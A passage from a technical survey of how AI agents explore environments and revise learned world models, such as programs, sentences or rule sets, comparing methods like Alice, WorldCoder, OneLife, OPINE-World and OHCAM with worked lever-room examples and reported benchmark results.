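This is easy to check by running Q on the stored data, but writing a revision that passes is harder. The language model has to know which old transitions the revision must still predict correctly, and the full record soon becomes too long to fit in its prompt. Seo and colleagues' main idea is to use failed revisions to choose which transitions to include.

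Suppose Q explains τ but breaks some old transitions. The set it breaks is

L = E(P; D) \ E(Q; D).

The old program handled these transitions together with others that Q still explains, so Q has exposed a difference that P did not represent. Alice sorts its explained transitions into groups called hypothesis classes. Two transitions start in the same class if the program has explained them without interruption since the same accepted version. When a rejected Q breaks part of a class C, Alice splits it in two:

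C_lost = C ∩ L and C_kept = C \ L.

Suppose that in the lever room the first accepted program explains both the 90 tile crossings and the thousand pulls with the key, so they share a class. The agent then pulls the lever without the key, and the door stays shut. The language model first proposes "the lever never opens the door", which explains the new transition and all the tile crossings but contradicts every pull with the key. Alice rejects it and splits the class into the 90 crossings and the thousand pulls. The next request to the language model includes one of those pulls. With one pull that opened the door and one that did not, the language model has enough evidence to write "the lever opens the door only if the agent holds the key", which passes the check.

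Alice also keeps the rejected program and uses it to sort later transitions from the old class into those the program explains and those it does not.

An actual revision followed the same pattern. In a level called Burglary, Baba pushed two blocks of text to the right, and the current program had no rule for pushing text. The first revision moved Baba and the text correctly. But in a transition recorded earlier, in a level called Off Limits, it also moved a tile and a wall that should have stayed still. Alice showed the language model that transition and accepted its next attempt.

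Each new request includes at most three transitions that the program predicted wrongly, each from a different class. Seo and colleagues varied the number of classes and the number of transitions per class on fixed data, and found that variety among these counterexamples helped more than their number. They scored the programs by balanced accuracy, a measure of how many different kinds of effect a program predicts correctly. The score was 0.621 with one transition from one class, 0.809 with three from one class, 0.932 with one from each of three classes, and 0.911 with three from each.

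### Choosing the next transition

Like Rudakov and colleagues' graph player, Alice keeps a map of the states it has reached and the actions it has tried. It chooses among pairs x = (s, a) where it has reached s but not yet taken a there, and gives each pair a two-part score.

The first part is novelty. A neural network turns each pair into a list of 384 numbers. Training pulls pairs from the same hypothesis class together and pushes pairs from different classes apart, using only classes with at least eight transitions. The novelty of a candidate is

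r_h(x) = log(1 + average distance to its 32 nearest neighbours),

where the neighbours come from the pairs the agent has already tried. The distances depend on the program's past failures, because those created the classes. Two situations that look different can therefore lie close together if no revision has ever separated them.

The second part favours classes with little evidence. If a class C contains |C| of the N transitions in all the classes used, its rarity is u(C) = −log(|C|/N). Alice cannot know the class of an action it has not tried, so it estimates a probability q(C | x) for each class from how closely the candidate resembles that class's average member. Then

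r_C(x) = Σ q(C | x) · u(C),

and the total score is

S(x) = r_h(x) + 0.05 · r_C(x).

Suppose three classes have 900, 90 and 10 transitions. With natural logarithms, their rarities are 0.11, 2.41 and 4.61. The table compares two candidates, X and Y. X is slightly more novel but probably belongs to the most common class, while Y probably belongs to the rarest.

| Candidate | Average distance | r_h | Probability of each class | r_C | Score |
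|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 3.72 | 0.52 |

Alice tries Y first. If X were a little more novel, with an average distance of 0.7, its score would rise to 0.58 and Alice would choose X. Because rarity has a weight of only 0.05, it mostly decides between candidates of similar novelty.

This exploration is only indirectly model-relative. The score uses the pattern of past mistakes to guess where the next one may be. It contains no prediction from the program and no estimate of whether the program is wrong about x. Before the first failure in the lever room, the crossings and the pulls with the key share one class, and nothing in the classes marks the key as important. The agent would pull the lever without the key because it hasn't tried that pair, and the pair's priority would depend on how the network happened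 to place it.

Seo and colleagues relate the score to an objective that combines the entropy of the candidates with the mutual information between a candidate and its class. This objective differs from expected information gain, because a candidate can reveal a lot about its class even when the program already predicts its outcome correctly.

### How accurate the programs became

The researchers let Alice explore 32 levels and tested its program on 2,476 transitions from human solutions of the same levels. A prediction counted as correct only if the whole next state matched exactly. They reported two measures:

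- *Overall accuracy* is the share of all test transitions that the program predicts correctly.
- *Balanced accuracy* first groups the transitions by action and effect, meaning which objects moved, appeared or disappeared. It then tests one transition from each group. The 2,476 transitions formed 595 groups.

Suppose 90 of 100 test transitions are ordinary steps in four directions, and the other ten each show a different rare effect. A program that can only predict ordinary steps has an overall accuracy of 90%. The four directions and ten rare effects make 14 groups, and the program gets four of them right, so its balanced accuracy is 29%.

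All the programs in the table came from the same language model, GPT-5.4, with a limit of 100 calls.

| Method | Original words: overall | Original words: balanced | Wonderland: overall | Wonderland: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.973 |
| WorldCoder | 0.920 | 0.862 | 0.568 | 0.198 |
| WorldCoder, using all 100 calls | not reported | not reported | 0.869 | 0.755 |

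The second row exaggerates the difference in Wonderland. Each run stopped if the language model failed 15 times in a row to produce an acceptable revision, and this ended the WorldCoder run after 57 calls. In another run, WorldCoder could keep collecting transitions until it had used all 100 calls. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.198 to 0.755, so most of the original gap came from the early stop. Alice was still well ahead, and it also led on eight levels that neither system had explored, with 0.959 to WorldCoder's 0.727.

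Another test shows why balanced accuracy matters. The researchers systematically tried actions in each of the eight unexplored levels and recorded up to 100,000 transitions per level. In Wonderland, the program from WorldCoder's main run correctly predicted 74.9% of these transitions but only 2.9% of the different effects. Alice's program scored more than 99% on both measures.

Alice differs from WorldCoder in both how it revises and how it explores, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Seo and colleagues therefore ran another test in which Alice could not explore and learned instead from the human solutions of the 32 levels. On the other eight levels, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.932 in Wonderland, compared with 0.734 for the better of two other program-writing systems given the same data. Better revision therefore accounts for a large part of Alice's success.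 Alice scored slightly higher, 0.959, with data it had collected itself, but it also had far more transitions to learn from.

They tested exploration by changing the score:

- Breadth-first search, which tries actions in the order it finds them, improved the program most slowly.
- Without the novelty term, Alice stayed within too small a part of the game.
- Without the rarity term, it collected many variants of effects it already knew. Accuracy also dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. The program had accepted a revision that fitted one narrow case, and the data contained too few other cases to expose the mistake.

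The last result shows that exploration also affects revision. A check against old transitions can reject a bad revision only if the agent has already collected a transition that the revised model predicts incorrectly.

Some mistakes survived because the agent rarely met the situations that would have exposed them. In this game, an object marked OPEN and an object marked SHUT destroy each other when they overlap. Alice's program predicted this when the controlled object caused the collision, but not when one pushed object pushed another into a wall. It also missed the rule that ROCK IS ROCK prevents rocks from turning into anything else, which matters only when a second sentence would otherwise transform them.

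The choice of language model mattered about as much as the choice of method. Alice's balanced accuracy in Wonderland ranged from 0.713 with GPT-5.4-mini to 0.992 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.4-mini, Alice did slightly worse than the lenient WorldCoder run with GPT-5.4.

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences such as 0.932 against 0.911 may be due to chance. The acceptance rule also relies on the game being deterministic and its states being exact lists of objects. If the door opened on only nine pulls in ten, no program that predicted a single outcome could explain every pull, so Alice could not find an acceptable revision.

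Seo and colleagues didn't try to save actions either. They limited calls to the language model, but a run could go 300,000 steps without a new revision before it stopped. That would be too many steps for an agent on ARC-AGI-3.

### Theories written as sentences

A theory does not have to be executable. In WorldLLM, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) write the agent's hypotheses as ordinary sentences, such as "if you give water to a seed, it becomes a plant". A language model reads the sentences together with a state and an action, and gives a probability to each possible next state. The system repeats three steps:

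1. An exploring agent collects transitions.
2. A language model proposes a new set of sentences, based on these transitions and on the ones the old sentences predicted worst.
3. The system compares the total log-probability that the old and new sentences give to the latest 150 transitions. It always accepts a set that scores higher. It accepts one that scores lower by d with probability e^(−d), or 37% of the time when d = 1.

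A bad prediction only lowers the score of a set of sentences, so no single transition refutes the set. The agent can therefore learn from inexact evidence, but unlike Alice, it has no guarantee that a revision keeps what the old version explained. Because the score covers only the latest transitions, the agent can also lose a correct rule that those transitions did not involve.

The test environment is a text game in which the agent moves between objects, picks them up and combines them. Water turns a seed into a plant, one plant makes a small animal grow, and two plants make a large animal grow. There is no task reward. Levy and colleagues compared three intrinsic rewards for the exploring agent:

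- *Surprise* is measured under the current set of sentences, H.
- *Progress per transition* is the absolute change in log P(s′ | s, a, H) between the previous set of sentences and the current one. Taking the absolute value means that forgetting also earns a reward.
- *Progress per type* averages that change over six types of transition, which the researchers defined by hand, and over time.

The table shows the improvement in predictions on a fixed test set, averaged over the whole of each run and across eight runs. A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions throughout, 0 means predictions no better than with no sentences, and a negative score means worse predictions than with no sentences. The last row is for a scripted agent that collected the same mix of transitions as the test set.

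| Exploration | Moving to an object | Picking up one object | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Progress per type | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Progress per transition | 0.98 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Random actions | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Same mix as the test | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

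Rewarding progress on each transition did worse than random actions. The agent collected mostly trivial transitions in which it walked to an object, so the sentences explained little else.

This happens because a written theory makes progress only when the system accepts a change to it, whereas a network makes a little progress with every training step. The system accepted about 20% of proposed changes at first but eventually only 2%. With five proposals per round, a 2% chance for each would leave about nine rounds in ten without a change and therefore without reward. The agent earned some reward early on, while it was learning to predict its own movements. After that it had nothing to maximise and went back to acting almost at random.

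Averaging over types and over time keeps the reward from vanishing at once. But the method's lead over random actions was smaller than the variation between runs, and the researchers had to supply the types. The method was also sensitive to how long old rewards lingered. If they faded too quickly, the agent repeatedly fell back to random behaviour, and if they faded too slowly, it kept pursuing progress that had ended long before. Kim and colleagues' slowly updated copy of a network involves the same trade-off. Levy and colleagues suggest adding a small surprise reward to prevent the collapse into random behaviour.

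Surprise worked best here, but two features of the game favored it. The game had no source of endless random outcomes, so the agent could not get stuck on noise. More complicated transitions also took longer sentences to describe, which made them less probable and so more rewarding. Levy and colleagues do not expect this pattern in more complex environments.

The resulting theories were weaker than the scores suggest. In a further test, the language model ranked the possible next states. With sentences from the surprise-seeking agent, it ranked the correct state in its top three 74% of the time for growing a plant, 29% for a large animal and 2% for a small one. Without sentences, all three figures were zero. But for picking up an object, the sentences lowered the figure from 100% to 67%.

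Training the language model directly on the transitions gave 100% for every type. Written theories were expected to carry over better to new situations, so the researchers reworded the game's descriptions. The written theories then scored 0% on all three kinds of growth, while the trained model scored 7%, 21% and 67%. Many of the accepted theories were lists of examples copied from the game, which no longer matched the new wording. The language model, Phi-3-mini, was small, and a stronger one might write more general rules. Penalizing long theories, as Levy and colleagues propose, might also help.

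### Programs for a random world

A program can represent randomness if it returns probabilities. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model for a version of the survival game Crafter, in which zombies and skeletons move partly at random. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode that ends if the player dies.

The model consists of many small laws, each a piece of Python with a precondition and an effect. For example, one law applies when a zombie is near the player, and its effect is to move the zombie one step closer. For every value that changed in a recorded transition, a language model writes a law that would explain the change. Many of these laws are wrong or contradict one another, so the system gives each law i a weight θ_i. If φ_i(v) is the probability that law i gives to a value v, the model's prediction is

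p(v) ∝ Π φ_i(v)^θ_i,

where the product runs over the laws that apply at that moment and make a prediction about the value. Suppose only one law applies, and it gives a zombie an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of moving right. With a weight of 1, the model predicts exactly that. With a weight of 1/2 the chances become 67% and 33%, and with a weight of 0 they are even, as if the law did not exist.

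The system chooses the weights that make the recorded transitions most probable. A counterexample then lowers a law's weight instead of refuting the program, and it affects only the laws that made a prediction about the mispredicted value. For example, the laws for crafting tools keep their weights when a zombie moves unexpectedly.

Random actions would collect data poorly in this game because the player would die before seeing most of it. OneLife therefore explores with a language model, which is instructed to discover as many of the game's mechanics as possible and keep a running summary of its findings. The researchers tell it what such games generally contain, including enemies, resources and tools, but not the specific rules. The language model chooses experiments using its own judgement, without a numerical signal such as novelty or information gain.

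The researchers tested the finished model by having it rank the true next state and six to ten false ones by probability. In one false state, for example, the player had crafted a tool without the materials. The table gives how often the true state ranked first and the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

| Model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
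|---|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 |
| OneLife's laws with an earlier method for fitting weights | 10.8% | 0.351 |
| Random model | 8.5% | 0.322 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 |

WorldCoder's result shows the problem with using a deterministic program to model a random world. The program predicts a single future, and if any detail differs from what happens, it cannot distinguish a likely outcome from an impossible one. OneLife did better than the earlier fitting method in 16 of 23 kinds of situation, including gathering, crafting and combat, but it still ranked the true state first less than one time in five.

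The model was more useful for comparing plans. In three tasks, Khan and colleagues simulated a good plan and a bad one, and the model ranked the good plan higher each time. In one task, a weak player had to defeat two zombies, either by making a sword first or by fighting at once. The model predicted a score of 2.03 for the sword plan, close to the true 2.0, but it predicted 1.67 for the immediate fight, well above the true 1.0.

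All the models in the table were learned from data collected with the same exploration method, so the differences between them come from how each was built from its data. The experiment does not show whether the language model chose better actions than an agent given a bonus for novelty or surprise would have.

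## What happens when the right explanation is not among the candidates?

An agent that chooses actions by comparing its hypotheses assumes that one of them is right. This assumption held in the lever room, where either the lever alone opened the door (H1) or the agent also had to hold the key (H2). Now suppose that both are false. The lever works only while a lamp on the wall is lit, the key makes no difference, and the lamp is off. The agent has not yet pulled the lever and still gives each hypothesis a probability of one half.

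| Action | Expected information gain | Disagreement (variance) | What happens | Effect on the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cross the familiar tile | 0 bits | 0 | The agent reaches the other side | None |
| B. Look at the screen | 0 bits | 0 | One of 16 patterns appears | None |
| C. Pull the lever without the key | 1 bit | 0.25 | The door stays shut | Refutes H1, seems to confirm H2 |
| D. Pull the lever with the key | 0 bits | 0 | The door stays shut | Refutes both |

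C scores highest on both signals. The agent tries it and the door stays shut, so the agent becomes certain of H2, and every action then scores zero. It stops exploring, fully confident in a false rule. D would have exposed the mistake, but the agent had no reason to try it because H1 and H2 both predicted that the door would open.

A count bonus does better here. Because it scores C and D equally, the agent tries both.

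### Telling hypotheses apart and refuting them all

Discrimination means finding out which of several hypotheses is right, while falsification means finding out that a hypothesis is wrong, which can be true of all of them at once. An agent needs falsification when its hypotheses are misspecified, which *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines as the case where no setting of a model's parameters can reproduce the true output.

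Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose a separate measure for each danger. The first, expected generalised information gain, judges the agent's new beliefs from the standpoint of someone who has the correct model. Suppose the agent allows a 1% chance that the door does the opposite of what a rule predicts. It then expects C to give it 0.92 bits about whether the lever needs the key. Someone who knew about the lamp would learn nothing about the key from a pull with the lamp off, and would still think both answers equally likely. The agent, however, is now 99% sure that the lever needs the key. From the better-informed standpoint, its gain is

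½ log₂(0.01/0.5) + ½ log₂(0.99/0.5) ≈ −2.3 bits.

So the experiment that looked most informative left the agent worse off than before.

The second measure, expected discriminatory information, is how well an experiment would separate the current model from a stated alternative. If the alternative in the lever room is the lamp rule, pulling C should give about 0.9 bits of evidence for it, because the agent already thought a shut door as likely as an open one. Pulling D should give about 6.5 bits, because both of the agent's hypotheses made a shut door very unlikely.

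This reverses the ranking, but only for an agent that has already thought of the lamp, and such an agent could add the lamp rule to its hypotheses. Catanach and Das suggest choosing a set of plausible alternatives, or measuring how sensitive the result is to small changes in the model. They also warn that an agent with a misspecified model can keep repeating similar experiments that never test the faulty assumption.

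Making the agent more cautious does not solve the problem either. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice as a game against an opponent who can distort the results up to a fixed limit, and favors experiments that stay informative in the worst case. This would make the agent trust C less, but it would not make D attractive, because D's expected score is already zero and its worst-case score can't be higher.

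### Looking outside the hypothesis set

Any score computed only from the predictions of H1 and H2 must be the same for D and the familiar tile, because the two hypotheses agree about both. A reason to try D has to come from another source, such as a record of untried actions, the agent's past errors, a goal that requires the door to open, or a model trained on different data.

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses past errors to estimate the excess risk of a prediction, which is its expected error minus the error that the best possible predictor would make. For squared error, the excess risk is (f − μ)², where f is the prediction and μ is the true average. If we record an open door as 1 and a shut one as 0, the agent predicts 1 for D, but the truth is 0. The excess risk is therefore 1, although the variance between the hypotheses is zero.

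The agent cannot calculate this directly because it does not know μ. Lahlou and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the first model's errors, using features such as how much data lies near each point. They then subtract an estimate of the noise from the predicted error. If the agent has usually been wrong where it had little data, the second model will predict a large error for D. Without a noise estimate, the score also counts randomness, and the agent may end up watching the screen.

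An example with a Gaussian process shows why the spread of a model's own predictions is not enough to guide exploration. Fitted to points at both ends of a range, the process underestimated its uncertainty in the middle. After five more points were added, its estimated uncertainty was almost zero everywhere, so a learner guided by that estimate would have had no reason to investigate the middle further.

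### Mixed results in a deterministic world

If the lamp sometimes changes, the agent can tell from its records that its description is missing something. Suppose it has pulled the lever ten times with the key in hand, and the door opened six times and stayed shut four times. In a deterministic environment, those ten situations must have differed in some way that the description leaves out.

*OPINE-World* uses such mixed results to guide exploration in the games of ARC-AGI-3. Its agent keeps three kinds of knowledge: notes in ordinary language, a table of observed effects, and a Python program that must reproduce every recorded transition. The table works as follows:

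1. Divide each picture into objects and give each object a type.
2. Group the observed effects by object type, action and context. At first, the context is the list of object types within one cell. An effect is a rough label, such as "position changed", "disappeared" or "no change".
3. Measure how mixed each group is, using the entropy of its effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiply by the number of observations, so that large mixed groups come first.
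4. Look for a further feature that would divide a mixed group into consistent ones. The system tests several features itself, and the language model that writes the program can propose others.
5. Accept a feature only if the records support it, then add it to the context.

For the ten pulls, the entropy is 0.98 if these are the only two effects seen so far. The calculation adds one imaginary observation of each effect, so even a perfectly consistent group has an entropy above zero. Splitting the pulls by whether the lamp was lit gives one group of six openings and one of four failures, and lowers the average entropy to 0.59. For a feature that the system tests itself, the entropy must fall by at least 0.05, and at least one group must contain at least three observations, at least 95% of which have the same effect. The lamp would meet both conditions.

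The system then tells the agent which groups still deserve attention. The priority of a group is

1 − (count of its most common effect) / (number of observations + 1).

| Group | Observations | Most common effect | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tried once | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ten pulls, lamp ignored | 10 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Four pulls with the lamp off | 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Six pulls with the lamp lit | 6 | 6 | 0.14 |

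The formula gives high priority both to groups with little evidence and to groups with conflicting evidence. A consistent group's priority falls to zero as the agent observes it more. If the door opens six times in ten in a group, that group's priority never falls much below 0.4, so the agent keeps returning to it until it finds a feature that explains the mixed results.

A lever that worked at random would also stay at 0.4 forever, so the researchers limit the method to deterministic games. Mixed results can also arise when the system misreads a picture or gives one type to two kinds of object. If the lamp had been off for all ten pulls, the group would look consistent, and the agent could discover the lamp's role only by testing a situation it had not tried. The system helps a little by listing feature values that the agent has seen but never tested.

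### Plans that may fail and direct probes

One of the two ways OPINE-World's agent tests its model is to plan a route to the goal with the current program and carry it out, as WorldCoder does. If a prediction fails, the agent abandons the plan and may collect a few more counterexamples before revising the program. If the lever room had a prize behind the door, an agent that believed H2 would fetch the key, pull the lever and find the door still shut. In pursuing the goal, it would perform D, the test that information gain had not selected.

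A failed plan can also show that the agent has misunderstood the goal. In one game the agent predicted that it would win by filling three cups at once. It filled all three and received no reward, so it dropped that idea.

The other way is to probe an unresolved effect directly, whether or not it is on a route to the goal. This matters when the agent's model has no concept for the mechanism it needs. A planner can't include the lamp in a route if the program doesn't connect the lamp with the door, so the agent uses its table of effects and its written notes to choose an experiment that might reveal the missing cause.

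To measure the table's effect, the researchers removed it and reran the 25 public games with the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a budget of 2,000 actions per game.

| Result on 25 games | With the effect table | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency score (RHAE, out of 100) | 78.4 | 58.2 |
| Games completed | 20 | 12 |
| Levels completed, out of 183 | 160 | 126 |

The difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004 in a paired test across the games). Random exploration did not make up for the missing table. In a comparison limited to 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0 and the version without the table scored 53.0. A third version, which also lacked the table but sometimes moved towards a random object instead of following its plan, scored 39.5.

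In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system found 920 distinct effects and the version without the table found 449. Repeated action sequences made up 6.0% of the full system's play and 14.4% of the other version's. In one game, the version without the table kept rearranging the same pieces into new configurations, none of which won, and never figured out how the buttons worked.

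These nine games exaggerate the typical difference because the researchers chose games where the runs differed, and the full system completed more levels in all nine. The count of effects also depends partly on how many levels the agent completed, since later levels introduce new objects and mechanisms. In the full set of 25 games, the researchers judged that seven pairs of runs did not differ meaningfully in which mechanisms the agent tested. In another game, the agent spent actions on an uncertainty unrelated to the goal.

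The table may help in two ways, by directing exploration and by helping the language model write the program. A separate experiment tested the second effect by giving every version the same 757 actions from one game. The full system's programs predicted 83.9% of unseen transitions exactly, compared with 71.6% without the table. The size of that gap is uncertain, because each version had five runs and the standard deviations were 9 and 12 points. But in the nine games, the version without the table correctly modelled 96.4% of the effects it saw, and its main problem was that it saw too few of them.

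### Adding complexity only when simple rules fail

Once an agent knows that its hypotheses are wrong, it needs new ones. The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of conditions, so listing them all in advance is impractical. OHCAM, the method in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026), starts with the simplest rules and adds conditions when they are needed to fit the data. It considers each possible effect of an action separately. For the effect "the door opens", it begins with rules such as "pulling the lever always opens the door" and "pulling the lever never opens the door".

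Each rule h gets a score that penalises both complexity and errors:

L(h) = (number of conditions) · log α + (number of wrong predictions) · log ε.

Jewett and colleagues set α to 0.1. In their experiments with a physical robot they also set ε to 0.1, so with base-10 logarithms each condition and each error costs one point. The ten pulls of the lever then give these scores:

| Rule | Conditions | Errors | Score |
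|---|---|---|---|
| The lever always opens the door | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| The lever opens the door if the lamp is lit | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The lever opens the door if the lamp is lit and the agent holds the key | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The lamp rule scores best. Adding the key doesn't improve the predictions, because the agent held it on every pull. If the door had failed to open only once, the first two rules would have tied at −1, since a single failure might be a misreading. In simulations without noise, the researchers penalized errors so heavily that one wrong prediction practically eliminates a rule.

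OHCAM does not have to test every combination. Adding a condition makes a rule apply less often, so it can remove false alarms but cannot recover an effect that the rule failed to predict. This gives an upper limit on the score of any rule made by adding conditions to h:

U(h) = (number of conditions + 1) · log α + (number of missed effects) · log ε.

For "the lever always opens the door", the limit is −1, better than its actual score of −4, so the search adds conditions to it. For the lamp rule, the limit is −2, worse than the −1 it already has, so a search for the single best rule stops there. Jewett and colleagues prove that this search always finds the best-scoring rule. Without noise, the search never generates a rule with more conditions than the true one needs.

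OHCAM keeps up to 128 good rules for each effect. It simulates short sequences of four actions and starts the one on which it expects the rules to disagree most. This is information gain again, but over a more useful set of hypotheses, which includes the possibility that an action does nothing. Suppose the agent in the lever room gives 10% probability to "the lever never opens the door" and splits the rest evenly between H1 and H2. The expected information gain from D is now 0.47 bits instead of zero. After C leaves the door shut, it rises to 0.68 bits, so the agent tries D and discovers that H2 is wrong too.

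Jewett and colleagues tested OHCAM on six standard planning problems, with 100 actions for learning. Its models solved at least 96% of new tasks in five of them. The best alternative, which learned from expert demonstrations, passed 95% in only two. In the sixth, about roads and traffic, OHCAM solved 70%, because one effect occurs only when someone destroys a road with a car on it, which the agent rarely encountered. Other learning methods did better with the data OHCAM collected than with random data, which suggests that its choice of actions helped independently of how it forms rules.

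On a real robot arm with noisy perception, OHCAM used 250 actions to learn about magnetic blocks and about wiping plates. It solved all 15 test tasks. A model without conditional effects solved 20% of the block tasks and 40% of the plate tasks.

OHCAM can only combine properties that its designers have supplied. If "the lamp is lit" is not one of them, it cannot find the lamp rule, however long it searches. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) instead asks a language model for new mechanisms when the prediction error is too large, then scores them and discards the weak ones. The language model can modify earlier candidates, so it does not have to find the right mechanism on the first attempt.

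*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) also lets the agent change its class of models, using a library of possible edits. The agent can report that the library is insufficient instead of choosing the best of several wrong models. With 32 experiments per environment, the method recovered the exact model in 89.5% of 400 new environments, compared with 79.5% for the strongest comparable method.

An agent that notices something is missing from its model may still fail to find the right explanation. *Unsatz* (2026) gave four language models 18 simulated systems that contained hidden variables, and the models solved 8 of 72 attempts. When the researchers gave them recordings of every hidden variable, they still solved only 17. On systems with no hidden variables, they solved 45 of 60. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out how the hidden variables change over time.

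### Checking a prediction by another route

An agent that learns from images may have no list of rules to extend. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, point out that a world model's estimate of its own uncertainty is reliable mainly where the model has plenty of data, and least reliable where the agent most needs guidance. They therefore check the model using two other models that learn easier tasks.

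The first proposes plausible futures for the current state. It can train on ordinary videos, which are far more plentiful than recordings of robots with every action labelled. The second is an inverse model, which guesses the action that would lead from one state to another. It learns to attend to the small part of the scene that the action affects. The method, called World Action Verifier, repeats this cycle:

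1. Generate several plausible future states.
2. Use the inverse model to infer an action that would lead to each one.
3. Ask the world model what each action would do.
4. Carry out the action whose predicted result is furthest from the proposed future.
5. Add the new transition to the data and retrain the world model and the inverse model.

The order matters because the world model is usually the weakest of the three when data are scarce. If it came first in the cycle, its unrealistic predictions would also cause errors in the inverse model.

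Liu, Feng and colleagues use a simplified linear system to show when the inverse task is easier. Suppose a state has 100 numbers, an action has 5, and only 10 of the state's numbers matter for recognising the action. If noise affects both tasks equally, their formula gives the world model at least 200 times the error of the inverse model after 200 transitions, and at least 110 times after 2,000. Real systems are not linear, but experiments in small grid worlds showed the same pattern: as the researchers added objects or floor tiles that changed colour at random, the world model got worse while the inverse model stayed accurate.

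In the grid worlds, the system could add 100 transitions to its data in each of three rounds. It reduced the world model's prediction error more than selecting transitions at random, by model uncertainty or by learning progress did, and it came close to an "oracle" that selected them using the world model's true error. On six simulated robot tasks, the world model's error over 32 predicted frames was lower with this system than with any practical alternative at every data size tested. Liu, Feng and colleagues report twice the sample efficiency and more than 22% better performance from the policies trained with the model.

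These tests measure model accuracy directly, so they are more relevant than game scores. However, the system chose from experience that other policies had already recorded, so the tests do not show how well it would reach informative places on its own. The researchers also used the randomly changing tiles only to test the models, not exploration. A proposed future and a predicted one could differ simply because the screen is random.

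The method could help in the lever room if the videos included someone pulling a lever while holding a key and the door staying shut. The first model might propose that future, and the inverse model would identify the pull as the action. The agent's world model would predict an open door, and the mismatch would lead the agent to try D. If every lever in the videos opened its door, the first model would be unlikely to propose a shut one, and D would remain untested.

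## Do language-model agents choose informative tests on their own?

OPINE-World and World Action Verifier both steer the agent towards informative actions, while OneLife leaves the choice to a language model. A capable language model might not need steering, because it can read the record of what has happened, notice what is still uncertain and pick an action that would resolve it. Whether it does so is easiest to judge when researchers know the correct model of the environment and can see every question the agent asks.

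### Finding a hidden automaton

Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, built such environments from deterministic finite automata. These are machines that read a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves the machine from its current state to exactly one next state, and the machine accepts the word if it ends in a state marked as accepting. For example, a machine that accepts every word containing at least one b needs two states, "no b so far" and "b seen". The letters act like actions, and the agent sees only whether the machine accepted the word.

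The agent can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, it gives a word and learns whether the hidden machine accepts it. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton and learns whether that automaton is correct. If not, the agent also receives a counterexample, a word on which the two machines differ.

Two classical algorithms, L* and TTT, solve this problem every time. Dana Angluin published L* in 1987, and its method is to propose a model, obtain a counterexample and refine:

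1. Use membership queries to find words that must leave the machine in different states. Two words do so if adding the same ending to both gives one accepted word and one rejected word.
2. Build an automaton with one state for each group of words not yet told apart, and submit it.
3. If a counterexample comes back, the automaton has merged two states that differ. Use more membership queries to find the difference, add a state and return to step 2.

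Every failed proposal adds at least one state, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. For the machine that looks for a b, L* needed six queries in all and TTT needed nine. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed three, proposing a machine that rejects everything, then one that accepts everything, then the right one.

That advantage disappeared on larger machines. Menaged and colleagues generated 80 automata with two to nine states and gave each agent twice as many queries as the better classical algorithm needed. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the machine in 85% of runs. With eight or nine, none of the six language models got above 25%. Three models that ran without extended reasoning, including GPT-5.4, identified no machines with four or more states. Even in its successful runs on the largest machines, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 45.8% more queries than the classical algorithm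 TTT.

An agent can fail because it asked the wrong questions or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the answers to good ones. To tell these apart, Menaged and colleagues gave the record of each failed run to three algorithms that infer an automaton from a fixed set of examples. If any of them recovered the correct automaton, the agent had enough evidence and misused it. If none did, they counted the run as a planning failure. All six models failed in both ways, and most of the weaker models' failures were planning failures. The split is approximate because the algorithms can fail to recover an automaton even when the evidence determines it.

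The agents also wasted queries by repeating words and proposals and by submitting automata that contradicted answers they already had. After about 60 queries, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wasted one in five, while L* and TTT never waste any. The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out new words whose answers the agent could have worked out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro relied heavily on equivalence queries, and in 92.5% of cases it made more proposals than the machine had states. This is sensible when every wrong proposal returns a counterexample. In the lever room, though, nobody tells the agent that H2 is false or which pull would prove it. The agents in the study therefore didn't have to do the hardest part of exploration, which is finding the evidence against their own model, and they still fell far behind.

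The set-up put the models at a disadvantage in two ways. They could not run code, so they could not write L* as a program and use it to choose their queries. The researchers also discarded each model's reasoning after every query and kept only the queries and answers. The results date from June 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### What went wrong in 160 replays

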